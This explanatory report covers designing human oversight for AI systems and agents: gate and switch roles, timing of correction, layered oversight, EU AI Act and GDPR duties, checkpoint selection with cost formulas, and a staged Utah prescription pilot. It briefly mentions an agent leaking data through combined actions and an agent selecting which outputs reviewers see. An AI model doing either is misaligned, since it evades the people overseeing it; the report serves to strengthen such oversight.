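# Building Human Oversight into AI Systems and Workflows

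## What human oversight is and the forms it takes

Human oversight of an AI system is supervision by people who can change what the system does or what happens as a result. It is usually meant to reduce risk by having someone notice an error, a malfunction or an unfair result and step in before it does harm. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires this supervision for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The practice is older than AI, and much of its vocabulary comes from researchers who have studied for decades how people supervise automatic machinery in aircraft, power stations and factories.

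*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes an everyday case. The head of a research group hands her professional correspondence to an agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools such as email and a calendar. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings, declines low-priority requests and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. Her correspondents include students, collaborators and journalists, and some of the material is confidential.

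The ordered steps from incoming message to sent reply form a workflow. A checkpoint is a defined point in that workflow where a person approves, changes, stops or inspects what the AI system does. The group head might have to approve every email to a journalist before the system sends it, or she might review the week's declined meetings on a Friday.

The position of a checkpoint matters because one that appears after the payment or message has gone out "records consent too late" (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026, *When Agents Act Unwatched*). Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Forty documents showed clearly how the agent reaches its tools, but only six showed clearly where the checkpoints are. The count covers only what developers publish, so it cannot show how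 many have built good checkpoints without describing them publicly. But Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in operational detail, so thin sources probably don't explain the low figure.

Whoever designs the workflow has to give a person the information, the time and the power to change what the AI system does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, state the requirement more exactly, as four conditions on the person:

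- **Causal power.** Some action open to the person really does avert the risk. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the person can disregard the ranking and report the fault. A broken stop button is a "pseudo-option", and so is an objection that the organisation ignores by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The person knows enough about the situation to see the risk coming and to pick the action that averts it.
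- **Self-control.** The person can decide on that action and carry it through. Watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles can be so dull that a normal person's attention drifts, and then this condition fails.
- **Fitting intentions.** The person wants to reduce the risk.

The conditions depend on time, which is not on the list. A reviewer (the person who decides at a checkpoint) with four seconds per case has little chance to learn anything and little choice. The conditions also seem to affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of people overseeing drones, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash.

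### Gates and switches

The common terms for a person's place in an automated process are "in the loop" and "on the loop", and people use them loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give two examples of what computer scientists call a human in the loop. One is an annotator who labels the training examples for which a learning system's predictions are least certain. The other is a manager who could, in theory, overrule an algorithm's hiring recommendation. The labeling process can't continue without the annotator, while the hiring process may run without the manager doing anything.

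Baum and Laux therefore define the terms by a person's causal role in the decision process rather than by the spatial picture. A person is in the loop, acting as a gate, if the process cannot produce an effective decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop, acting as a switch, if the process produces decisions by default without them, but they can intervene to prevent, modify or override a decision, or to change the process itself.

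The simplest way to tell a gate from a switch is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If the agent's drafts wait until the group head clicks "send", she is a gate, and the mail piles up when she goes on holiday. If each draft leaves after ten minutes unless she stops it, she is a switch, and everything goes out unchecked while she is away. A designer has to know whether the organisation can better tolerate delays or unchecked actions.

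Two borderline cases clarify the definitions. A mandatory sign-off is a gate however routine it has become, because nothing takes effect without it. A person on the loop who watches closely and decides not to intervene has made no causal difference to that output, but Baum and Laux do not regard her as idle, because she would have stopped the output if it had been defective. If she does intervene, she becomes a necessary cause of that one result, as a person in the loop would be. The two roles differ only across the whole run of decisions, since a gate is necessary for every decision and a switch only for those she alters.

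An older way of classifying automation does not follow this distinction. In 1978 the engineers Sheridan and Verplank drew up a scale of ten levels, reproduced in Shneiderman's *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which runs from a computer that offers no help to one that decides everything and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer executes its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it executes automatically. This is one of nine steps on the scale, no larger than the step from 4 to 5, but it changes the default, because the computer now acts if the human does not respond. Level 5 is therefore a gate, while level 6 is a switch with a veto window, a set time in which a person may stop an action that otherwise goes ahead. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, so nobody can stop that action.

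Shneiderman objects to the scale for a different reason. A single line from human control to automation suggests that more of one must mean less of the other, but he thinks good design can provide a lot of both. He adds that Sheridan himself was surprised at how seriously people took the levels. Baum and Laux present their distinction as a complement to such scales. For someone building a checkpoint, the causal question is more useful than the scale because it has a definite answer that a tester can observe.

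### When the correction comes

A switch can act at different moments, and Baum and Laux distinguish three timings.

In synchronous correction, a person monitors the system as it runs and can intervene before a decision takes effect. In asynchronous correction, a person reviews what the system has done, for example in daily logs or a weekly audit, and changes its future behavior by adjusting its settings or having it retrained. Synchronous correction can still be slow, as when an office holds back a week's decisions so that a reviewer can pull any of them before Friday's release.

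In anticipatory correction, a person sets limits on a system's operation before it acts and revises them in light of what it then does. Every design choice constrains later behaviour, but Baum and Laux distinguish anticipatory correction from ordinary design by three features. The person sets the limits while the provider (the organisation that develops the system or puts it on the market) still has it in operation. The limits suit one particular deployment, meaning one deployer's use of the system. Most important, someone can inspect the results and revise the limits, whereas a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts as design.

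Their worked example is a self-driving car with one person aboard:

| What the car does | What the person can do | Form of involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Changes lane | Must confirm each change | Gate |
| Picks a route to avoid traffic | Can override the route, which otherwise stands | Switch, synchronous |
| Brakes in an emergency | Cannot react in time, but can adjust the sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand | Switch, anticipatory |

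Within a single journey, the same person is a gate for one decision and a switch for two others. The question "does this car have a human in the loop?" can therefore be answered only for a specific decision. The same is true of an agent with access to email, a calendar and a payment system, so a buyer learns very little from a vendor's claim that a product keeps "a human in the loop".

A single form of oversight can also combine all three timings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), on AI models that write, defend and attack software, has a five-level scale whose critical break is in the same place as Baum and Laux's. At level L2, a person approves each action. At L3, a person defines in advance an envelope of reversible actions with bounded consequences, can veto or halt the system while it works inside that envelope, and audits a sample afterwards.

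Anticipatory oversight is especially important for agents. If the group head approves every email, the agent saves her little work, but if she looks only at totals, she misses what she cares about. Baum and colleagues imagine a week in which the agent declines a series of meetings, each for a sound reason, because the slot was taken or the topic was peripheral. Most of the refusals go to students, who tend to ask at short notice and so lose out to earlier commitments. A synchronous reviewer would have approved each refusal. A weekly review might reveal the pattern, but only if she had thought to check how students were affected, and by then they would already have missed their supervision.

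Their remedy is a written agenda, which the group head sets before the agent starts and revises after each inspection. It specifies what the agent should pursue, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter when no rule applies, and when it must hand a decision back to her. Escalation triggers, the conditions for handing a decision back, might include high uncertainty, an unfamiliar kind of case, high stakes or a drift across many actions. This form of anticipatory oversight still relies on checkpoints, but the group head decides in advance when the agent must stop at one.

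The proposal is a philosophical argument with an invented example, and nobody has yet shown that a busy professional would keep such an agenda up to date. Baum and colleagues warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation produces agendas and inspection records that do not change what the agent does. They also accept that if current technology cannot make a high-risk agent follow its agenda and leave a readable trail, the organisation should postpone the deployment.

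### Why being in the loop is not yet oversight

A person who clicks "approve" on every case without reading it is a gate, because the process depends on her, but she doesn't reduce any risk. Baum and Laux therefore define a human overseer by more than causal position. An overseer is someone who is systematically prepared and in a position to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from the AI system. On their account, an overseer always has a switch role, and a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a perfunctory person in the loop.

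That last step can look like a play on words, because a reviewer at a gate who reads the file and refuses to sign has surely overseen something. Baum and Laux would reply that she then has two roles, as part of the process and as its supervisor. Whether to reserve "oversight" for the second role is partly a matter of taste. Either way, a gate guarantees only that somebody acted, and the designer has to provide the knowledge, preparation and authority separately.

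The double role is common and causes trouble. Someone whose approval the work depends on has a stake in keeping it moving. She also grows used to the system's suggestions, which encourages automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The familiarity that makes her good at the task also takes away some of the distance she needs to judge it. Baum and Laux give the example of a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care. After long use, the system's predictions have shaped the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger, so the clinician can still override an alert, but no longer with fully independent judgement.

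Often no second person is available, so Baum and Laux treat the double role as a design problem and offer two remedies. The first is to have a structurally independent person at a higher level, who has the distance that the front-line operator lacks, review patterns or check compliance. The second is to have the system show the operator where their judgement disagrees with an independent benchmark. Baum and Laux do not claim that either remedy removes the tension.

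### The layers of an oversight arrangement

The first remedy presupposes that oversight has levels. A seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, produced a framework for describing them in the summer of 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues) reports on the discussions among computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out the framework.

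One definition of human oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law call for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe. It is deliberate because an organisation has to appoint particular people to do it, train them and give them a place in its structure.

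The architecture has two layers. The task layer contains the work itself, the AI system, its users and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the work of supervising the task layer, and has its own people, organisation and often software. In the main example, a hospital uses an AI tool to look for bleeding in head CT scans. The tool highlights suspect regions and gives a probability, and a radiologist interprets the scan and signs the report. This work belongs to the task layer, as do the clinical protocols and the hospital's imaging system. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses, clinical safety officers who watch for a decline in the tool's performance, software that records diagnoses for audit, and the hours the hospital sets aside for oversight.

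Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three levels. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight reviews many cases together and changes the system or how people use it. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At every level, people monitor, assess the risk, decide and then intervene. The result of an intervention feeds back into the next round of monitoring.

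| Step | Real-time: the reporting radiologist | Systemic: senior radiologists, safety teams, system designers | Compliance: compliance officers, regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Compares the tool's flags with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans | Track alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports, weekly or monthly | Read audit findings, adverse-event reports and evidence of unapproved use |
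| Assess | Judges how likely and how serious harm to this patient is | Ask whether the model has drifted, or whether workload or the interface is to blame | Judge whether failures exceed the permitted risk or breach the approval |
| Decide | Accepts, rejects or ignores the output | Follow set procedures, for example in a safety review board | Follow formal regulatory procedure, with little room for discretion |
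| Intervene | Overrides the tool, looks again, seeks a second opinion or alerts the clinical team | Retrain the model, redesign alerts, or restrict or suspend use | Order retraining, restrict deployment or withdraw certification |

The levels depend on one another. A radiologist who sees the tool miss the same kind of bleed three times can correct the reports but cannot retrain the model, so she has to report the problem to a higher level. A safety team that sees only monthly averages may overlook an error that any radiologist would call dangerous. The radiologist also both uses the tool and oversees it in real time, a dual role that worries Baum and Laux, so an independent view has to come from the two levels above.

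The levels match the three timings closely but not exactly. Real-time oversight is synchronous, and systemic oversight is largely asynchronous. Compliance is harder to place because Gaube and colleagues describe it at one point as monitoring "in real-time", but in their hospital example it consists of periodic audits and responses to serious incidents, which seems more realistic. Anticipatory oversight has no level of its own. Gaube and colleagues introduce it for systems made of several interacting models or agents, where they expect that real-time oversight may be infeasible and that people will have to build in guardrails before deployment.

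Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template that an organisation fills in level by level, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and the head scans. These were exercises on paper, so they cannot show that the template prevents harm. In the hiring case, though, writing down the roles and decision thresholds of the two formally designated overseers exposed the risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

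## What the law requires designers to provide

The EU's AI Act requires providers to build systems that people can oversee, and deployers to appoint people who are able to oversee them. Both duties apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, so designers first have to find out whether theirs is one.

### Which systems the duties cover

An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, where EU law already requires an outside body to assess the product. It can also have a use on the closed list in Annex III to the Act, which covers eight areas and includes uses in recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and border control.

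Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a company can't avoid the second route by putting a person between the system's output and the decision and calling the system advisory. The Commission reasons that classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system, which a human reviewer doesn't change.

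Article 6(3) exempts a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves finished human work, compares finished decisions with earlier patterns, or prepares an assessment, but never one that profiles people. The reviewer's role can help a provider show that a task is preparatory, but requiring a human to take part is not enough to earn the exemption. For instance, a tool that gives a benefits official the relevant legal provisions may count as preparatory, but one that recommends what to do with the case does not. A provider also cannot earn the exemption by splitting an agent into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission would assess linked actions together where they jointly serve a high-risk purpose.

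In *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, Bauer (2026) interprets the European Commission's draft as depending on whether the person can actually overturn the output. The draft's paragraphs on human involvement contain no such test and are stricter than Bauer's interpretation, because human review gains the provider nothing whether or not the reviewer can overturn the output. The closest passage concerns tools that flag departures from past decisions. The Commission wants any later human review in those cases to be "meaningful and comprehensive", covering what the original assessor considered as well as the tool's result. The draft is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

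### What the provider must build

If a system is high-risk, the law requires that people be able to overturn its outputs. Article 14(1) requires the provider to design and develop the system, including its human-machine interface, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The purpose, under Article 14(2), is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* includes risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse and emphasises those that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied.

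The risk assessment is the natural place to start. Each remaining risk needs a sign that a person can notice and an action they can take. Foreseeable misuse probably includes an official with a long queue accepting every proposed payment unread, so a provider can't safely treat inattentive reviewers as someone else's responsibility.

Article 14(3) requires oversight measures to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. Where technically feasible, the provider builds some of them into the system before sale, such as a stop control or a hold on large payments. The provider identifies others for the deployer to carry out, such as a training course or a minimum number of staff per shift.

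The Act allows either kind of measure or both. But Article 14(1) is a duty about design, so a provider that writes "a qualified person should check all outputs" in the manual and builds nothing may not meet it. A manual can't give a reviewer a control that the software lacks. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, cites recital 73 in the Act's preamble, which calls, "where appropriate", for built-in constraints that the system itself cannot override.

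Article 14(4) lists what the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". A guide from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), suggests practical measures for each ability. The guide came out of the country's regulatory sandbox, a scheme for trying out the rules with companies, and has no legal force. One of its two invented examples is a system that proposes aid payments to families, which a public official then approves or changes. Most of the following table comes from AESIA's suggestions, with details added where the guide gives only a heading.

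| Ability in Article 14(4) | What the designer supplies | In the aid system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Documentation of known limits, a monitoring display, alerts | The display shows how accurate past predictions were and whether similar families received similar proposals |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training that ends in an assessment, and a test mode that produces deliberate errors | In a test, the system proposes an amount out of line with the family's income, and the official has to catch it |
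| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Explanations that run from general to detailed, in language suited to the reader, with counterfactuals | The official sees which change in the family's circumstances would have altered the proposal |
| (d) Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | An override control, a way to handle the case without the system, a log of both the proposed and the final action | The official sets another amount, and the log keeps both figures |
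| (e) Intervene, or stop the system in a safe state | A stop control, a defined safe state, a plan for carrying on the work | Open applications move to manual processing |

Point (b) is the hardest to turn into a product feature. Awareness of the bias probably doesn't protect people very much, yet the wording requires only that overseers can "remain aware" of it, which an on-screen warning might seem to satisfy. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their experience. AESIA's deliberate errors at least measure the problem, but AESIA confines them to test environments because a planted error in live use could cause real harm. The results therefore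 show how alert a reviewer is during training, but not six months later.

In point (d), reversing an output requires more than overriding it. An official can override a proposal before the money leaves, but reversing it afterwards means recovering a payment that a family may already have spent. Designers have to identify the outputs that nobody can undo and put the control before those outputs take effect. Point (e) raises a similar problem with AESIA's other example, an insulin pump. A patient is not safe for long if the pump simply stops delivering insulin, so the safe state has to include another way of giving the dose.

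Three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight roughly match points in this list. Points (a) and (c) concern what the person knows, (d) and (e) what the person can do, and (b) touches on self-control. The fourth, that the person wants to reduce the risk, does not appear in Article 14, but the EDPS includes it among its recommendations for choosing operators.

Article 14(4) does not require a person to approve each decision, so in the terms used earlier, a switch can be enough. AESIA nevertheless recommends approval of each action for most high-risk uses, even at high volume. It also advises against being "on the loop", by which it means intervening only after the system has acted. Because that advice is about late correction, it does not settle whether a veto window would be enough.

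### The two-person rule

Article 14(5) does require a gate for remote biometric identification, which is identifying a person at a distance by matching their face or another bodily feature against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The provider's measures must ensure this. In practice, that means two distinct accounts, a hold on any action until both people have confirmed the match, and a record of each decision. The Act does not define "separately", but a designer who takes the word seriously would hide the first reviewer's verdict from the second, who might otherwise just agree with it.

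The rule does not apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. Authorities have strong reasons to use such systems in these areas, so the rule may cover fewer cases than its wording suggests. A provider who sells in several countries would need to make the second confirmation configurable, with two-person confirmation as the default.

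### What the deployer must add

*Article 26* of the EU AI Act requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system and keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. Employers must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. If an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell them that it is using the system.

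Each of these duties depends on something in the design. A deployer can keep logs only if the system writes them, and can suspend a system the whole office relies on only if there is another way to do the work. "Authority" depends partly on software permissions. If only a manager's account can reject an output, a trained reviewer with an ordinary account lacks the authority to reject it.

The Act has no sentence plainly requiring deployers to keep a high-risk system under human supervision. In Principle notes that Article 26(2), read literally, settles only who should oversee the system if anybody does. In Principle still concludes that the duty exists, because the instructions must describe the oversight measures and deployers must follow the instructions. That seems the better reading, given the Act's stated aims, but it makes the duty depend on the instructions, so a provider who leaves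 the oversight measures vague weakens the deployer's duty as well as its own compliance.

Enforcement is also difficult because, as Bauer argues, an authority can see that a deployer assigned and trained someone but cannot easily see whether that person would catch an error. A log of proposed and final actions helps a little, since it shows when a reviewer never changes anything. But an authority can't tell from the log alone whether that reviewer is missing errors or the system rarely makes them.

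### Decisions that are "solely automated"

The same process may also fall under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Affected people therefore need a way to reach a human, which Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not mention.

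In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice considered how much human involvement at the end of an automated process matters. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given a bank a poor score for a loan applicant, and the bank refused her the loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its customers made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would otherwise have owed the applicant no explanation under the rules on automated decisions.

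The Court set no threshold for "strongly", so a designer cannot calculate a safe rate of disagreement. But under the judgment, a process may still fall under Article 22 even if a human signs the final letter.

The two tests can come apart in either direction:

- **Outside Article 22, but in breach of Article 14.** A loan officer reads each file, interviews the applicant and treats an AI credit score as one factor among several, often deciding against it. The decision is not solely automated. But the provider delivered a bare number, with no account of the system's limits, no help in interpreting it and no means of spotting a fault. The officer's diligence doesn't cure the defective design.
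- **Meets Article 14, but in breach of Article 22.** An employer's system rejects job applicants automatically. Trained recruiters watch it through a well-designed display, and can stop it or reverse any rejection before the post is filled. If that oversight is adequate to the risk, the system can satisfy Article 14. Yet most applicants receive a rejection that no person has considered. Unless an exception applies, this infringes Article 22.

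A designer therefore has to check separately what a person contributed to each decision, as evidence for the GDPR, and what the system enables its overseers to do, as evidence for Article 14 of the EU AI Act.

The EDPS, which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, warns that adding a human does not in itself ensure better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability. Its September 2025 TechDispatch briefing expressly offers no legal interpretation, but its examples show how people with formal authority over a decision can lose actual control of it. In 2017, Durham Constabulary in England introduced a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers had the final say over custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the score. When people rely this heavily on recommendations, the EDPS advises deployers to oversee the system as if it were operating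 autonomously.

Overseers can lack authority from the start. In 2020 the English exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. The EDPS briefing defines an operator as someone with both proper training and enough authority to override the system, so the group's members were not operators by that definition. The EDPS also wants systems to detect cases they cannot handle, such as a benefits claim in which the income records conflict with the declared income, and pass them to a person. It cautions that a system will not do this unless somebody builds the mechanism.

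### When the duties apply, and the missing standard

The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because an amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Under the European Commission's timeline, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 22 of the GDPR has applied since 2018, so an organisation that automates decisions about people can't wait for the later dates.

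The duties apply to systems already on the market when they take effect only if the design changes significantly afterwards. The amended transitional rules, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, make an exception for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private company with an older system may therefore have no duty to comply until it significantly redesigns the product, when it would have to add oversight to software built without it.

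Technical standards should eventually give designers more detail on what is enough to comply. Once the European Commission has published the reference of a harmonised European standard in the EU's Official Journal, a system that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The relevant draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight. AESIA listed it as still under development in December 2025. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on complying with the high-risk requirements, since its May 2026 draft deals only with classification.

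## Choosing where a person must decide

Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, Article 14 does not specify which actions a person must approve, so someone has to go through the system's possible actions and choose.

Scientists, AI companies and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 agreed that people should make decisions at defined points in an agent's work, because they can't approve every step of a long chain of actions. They also agreed that the amount of oversight should depend on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and that approval requirements can loosen if the agent proves reliable. They set no thresholds, so the designer has to work them out.

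### Rating the actions

The designer starts with a list of everything the system can do, taken from its permissions rather than its job description. If an agent's job is to answer delivery questions but its account can also issue refunds, refunds go on the list. Each action then gets four ratings:

- **Harm.** How bad would a wrong action be, and for whom?
- **Reversibility.** Can someone undo it, how quickly and at what cost?
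- **Sensitivity.** Does it touch personal data, confidential material or someone's legal position?
- **Uncertainty.** How often is the system wrong about this kind of action, and how unusual is the case?

Uncertainty depends partly on the case, since the same refund may be routine for one customer and unusual for another. Singapore's governance framework for agents accounts for this by asking organisations to require approval for unusual behaviour, as well as for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, and anything beyond limits the user has set.

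Some actions are harmless alone but risky in combination. In *Agent-Native Applications*, Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026) give the example of an agent that may be leaking data when it reads a database and then sends a message outside the organisation. The list of actions that require a person's decision should therefore include risky sequences as well as single actions.

Take an invented online shop whose agent carries out 1,000 customer requests a day:

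| Action | Per day | Harm if wrong | Reversibility | Sensitivity | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a delivery question | 600 | Small | Easy, with a correction | Low | Low |
| Change a delivery address | 200 | Moderate, since a thief may get the parcel | Easy until dispatch | Medium | Medium |
| Refund a customer | 190 | Depends on the amount | Poor once the money has gone | Medium | Medium |
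| Close an account for suspected fraud | 10 | Serious for an innocent customer | Slow | High | High |

### Matching the checkpoint to the action

Closing an account should have a gate. If the reviewer is busy or away, the account stays open, and an innocent customer loses nothing. A gate suits any action that does serious harm and is hard to undo. But every case takes a reviewer's time and makes somebody wait. Luo and Leon-Garcia also warn that the quality of review can fall when requests come too often or under time pressure.

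An address change can have a veto window because the parcel stays in the warehouse until the van leaves at five. Most changes go through with no extra work, and a reviewer stops the few that look wrong. The window has to close before the action becomes irreversible. Someone also has to be on duty while it is open, so a two-hour window that opens at midnight doesn't work if the staff arrive at eight.

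For small refunds, the shop can use batch review, in which a reviewer goes through the day's cases together. The reviewer can then notice patterns that wouldn't be visible in a single case, such as eleven refunds to the same address. The money has usually gone by then, so batch review works only for losses the shop can afford.

A reviewer only needs to check a sample of the delivery answers. Checking 30 of the 600 shows roughly how often the agent is wrong, though most of the wrong answers stay uncorrected. The sample has to be random, because if the agent picks the answers it is unsure about, the reviewer never sees its confident mistakes.

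Limits set in advance don't slow the agent down or take a reviewer's time on each case, but they cover only what somebody thought of beforehand. The shop might forbid any refund above the price of the order and cap the total refunded to each customer. The cap matters because a dishonest customer could avoid a threshold for review by splitting one large refund into several small requests.

The designer can also remove the action altogether. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator declined some high-risk tasks. For others, it asked the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences and required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. If the shop's agent never needs to delete an order history, its account should not have permission to do so.

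### Who asks for the review

A designer can't fix every review point beforehand. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe three sources of a review request in applications built around agents.

The specification, a file that states what the application may do, can require review of specific actions. For example, it might let an agent read files freely but require approval to write a note. These requirements cover the cases the designer foresaw.

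An agent can also ask for help when it is uncertain or its instructions are unclear. The request goes to the orchestrator, the software that coordinates the agents' tasks, which decides whether to pass it to a person. This helps with ambiguous cases but not with errors the agent makes confidently.

The orchestrator can itself request review when it detects a pattern across many actions, such as mounting costs. It can monitor more of the workflow than any single agent can, but someone still has to decide which patterns should trigger a review.

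The specification can also let software handle some cases without human review. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, the software that checks each interaction can allow it, block it, clean it up or escalate it to a person. If an outgoing message contains a customer's card number, the software can remove the number and send the rest without involving a reviewer.

The amount of review varies between applications. In Luo and Leon-Garcia's prototype, a research assistant averaged 1.3 reviews and 16.8 tool calls per run, while a supply-chain application averaged 9.3 reviews and 32.2 tool calls. A script approved every request, so the runs showed that requests reached a decision point but did not test how well people would have decided.

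### When a gate pays

For refunds, the shop has to decide how large an amount justifies a gate. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the reviewer catches a wrong one, L the loss that catching it avoids, and c the cost of one review. On average, a gate saves p × d × L per action, so it pays when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that 2% of refunds are wrong, the reviewer catches 70% of those, and each review costs €4. Out of 1,000 refunds, 20 are wrong and the reviewer catches 14. The reviews cost €4,000, so each error caught has to save about €286 on average for review to break even. If fatigue cuts the catch rate to 30%, the reviewer catches only six errors, and that figure rises to about €667.

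Delay and wrongly refused refunds add to the cost. Let w be the cost of the delay, f the chance that the reviewer refuses a correct action, and B the loss when that happens. The condition becomes

p × d × L > c + w + (1 − p) × f × B

If the delay costs €1 per refund, and reviewers refuse 2% of correct refunds, losing €50 of business each time, the right-hand side is €5.98. The break-even loss is then about €427 with an alert reviewer and almost €1,000 with a tired one. The shop might therefore set its gate at €450, provided it measures d instead of assuming it.

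L is the loss avoided by refusing the refund, which may be less than the refund amount shown on the screen. If the shop usually recovers half of a mistaken refund, the break-even refund is twice as large as it would be if the shop recovered nothing.

The formula also works badly for some decisions. An average can obscure a rare disaster, so a designer should work out the worst plausible loss separately. When the agent wrongly closes an account, the customer bears most of the loss. An organisation that counts only its own losses will build too few gates, which is one reason why the law protects rights as well as property. The calculation doesn't apply where the law requires a person to decide.

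### Whether the reviewers can keep up

Suppose the shop required approval for every request. At five minutes each, 1,000 requests a day would take about 83 hours to review. Two reviewers working six hours each have 12 hours, enough for 144 requests. The shop would need 14 reviewers, or its two reviewers would have to spend only 43 seconds on each request. At that pace, they would still review every request but would have little time to learn anything about it.

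With the checkpoints chosen above, and assuming that 40 refunds a day exceed €450, the work fits:

| Checkpoint | What the reviewers examine | Minutes per day |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 40 large refunds and 10 account closures, five minutes each | 250 |
| Veto window | The 40 most unusual address changes, three minutes each | 120 |
| Batch review | One list of 150 smaller refunds | 60 |
| Sampling | 30 delivery answers, three minutes each | 90 |
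| **Total** | | **520 of 720** |

The remaining 200 minutes leave room for 40 more five-minute cases, which the shop will need for requests from the agent or the orchestrator. Requests also arrive unevenly. On a day when a supplier recalls a product, refunds pile up at the gate, and the shop soon notices because customers complain. But address changes that reviewers don't reach in time go through unchecked when their veto windows close, possibly without anyone noticing. The shop can have the software hold address changes whenever the reviewers' queue exceeds a set length, which turns the veto window into a gate until they catch up.

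If the formula produces more gates than the staff can handle, the designer shouldn't simply shorten the reviews. Each gate saves more than it costs at five minutes a case, which is an argument for hiring. Until it hires, the shop can keep the gates with the largest expected savings and put tighter limits on the other actions.

### Relaxing a gate as evidence builds up

A new system has no track record, so p is a guess. The usual approach is to start with a gate on every case and relax it in stages. A Utah pilot that began in October 2026 does this for prescriptions. An app from Nolla Health examines photographs of a patient's face and can issue a first prescription for acne. The one-year pilot covers only topical treatments for mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a human doctor, according to Sunil (2026), in *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without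 a doctor*.

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives the company's account of the three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review and approve every prescription before the patient receives it. This stage lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app issues prescriptions directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This stage lasts at least eight weeks.
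3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

To move to the next stage, the company must meet safety targets, including 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. It also needs written approval from the state, so it cannot relax the requirements on its own.

A clean record is weaker evidence than it seems. If the app made errors in 3% of cases, it would still get through 100 cases without one about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, 100 cases without an error therefore rule out only error rates above about 3%, and 500 rule out rates above about 0.6%. The limit is roughly three divided by the number of cases.

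That is weak evidence about serious harm, which is probably much rarer than 3% with acne creams. The 95% agreement target is even looser. If physicians disagree with five of 100 prescriptions, the true disagreement rate could be as high as about 10%.

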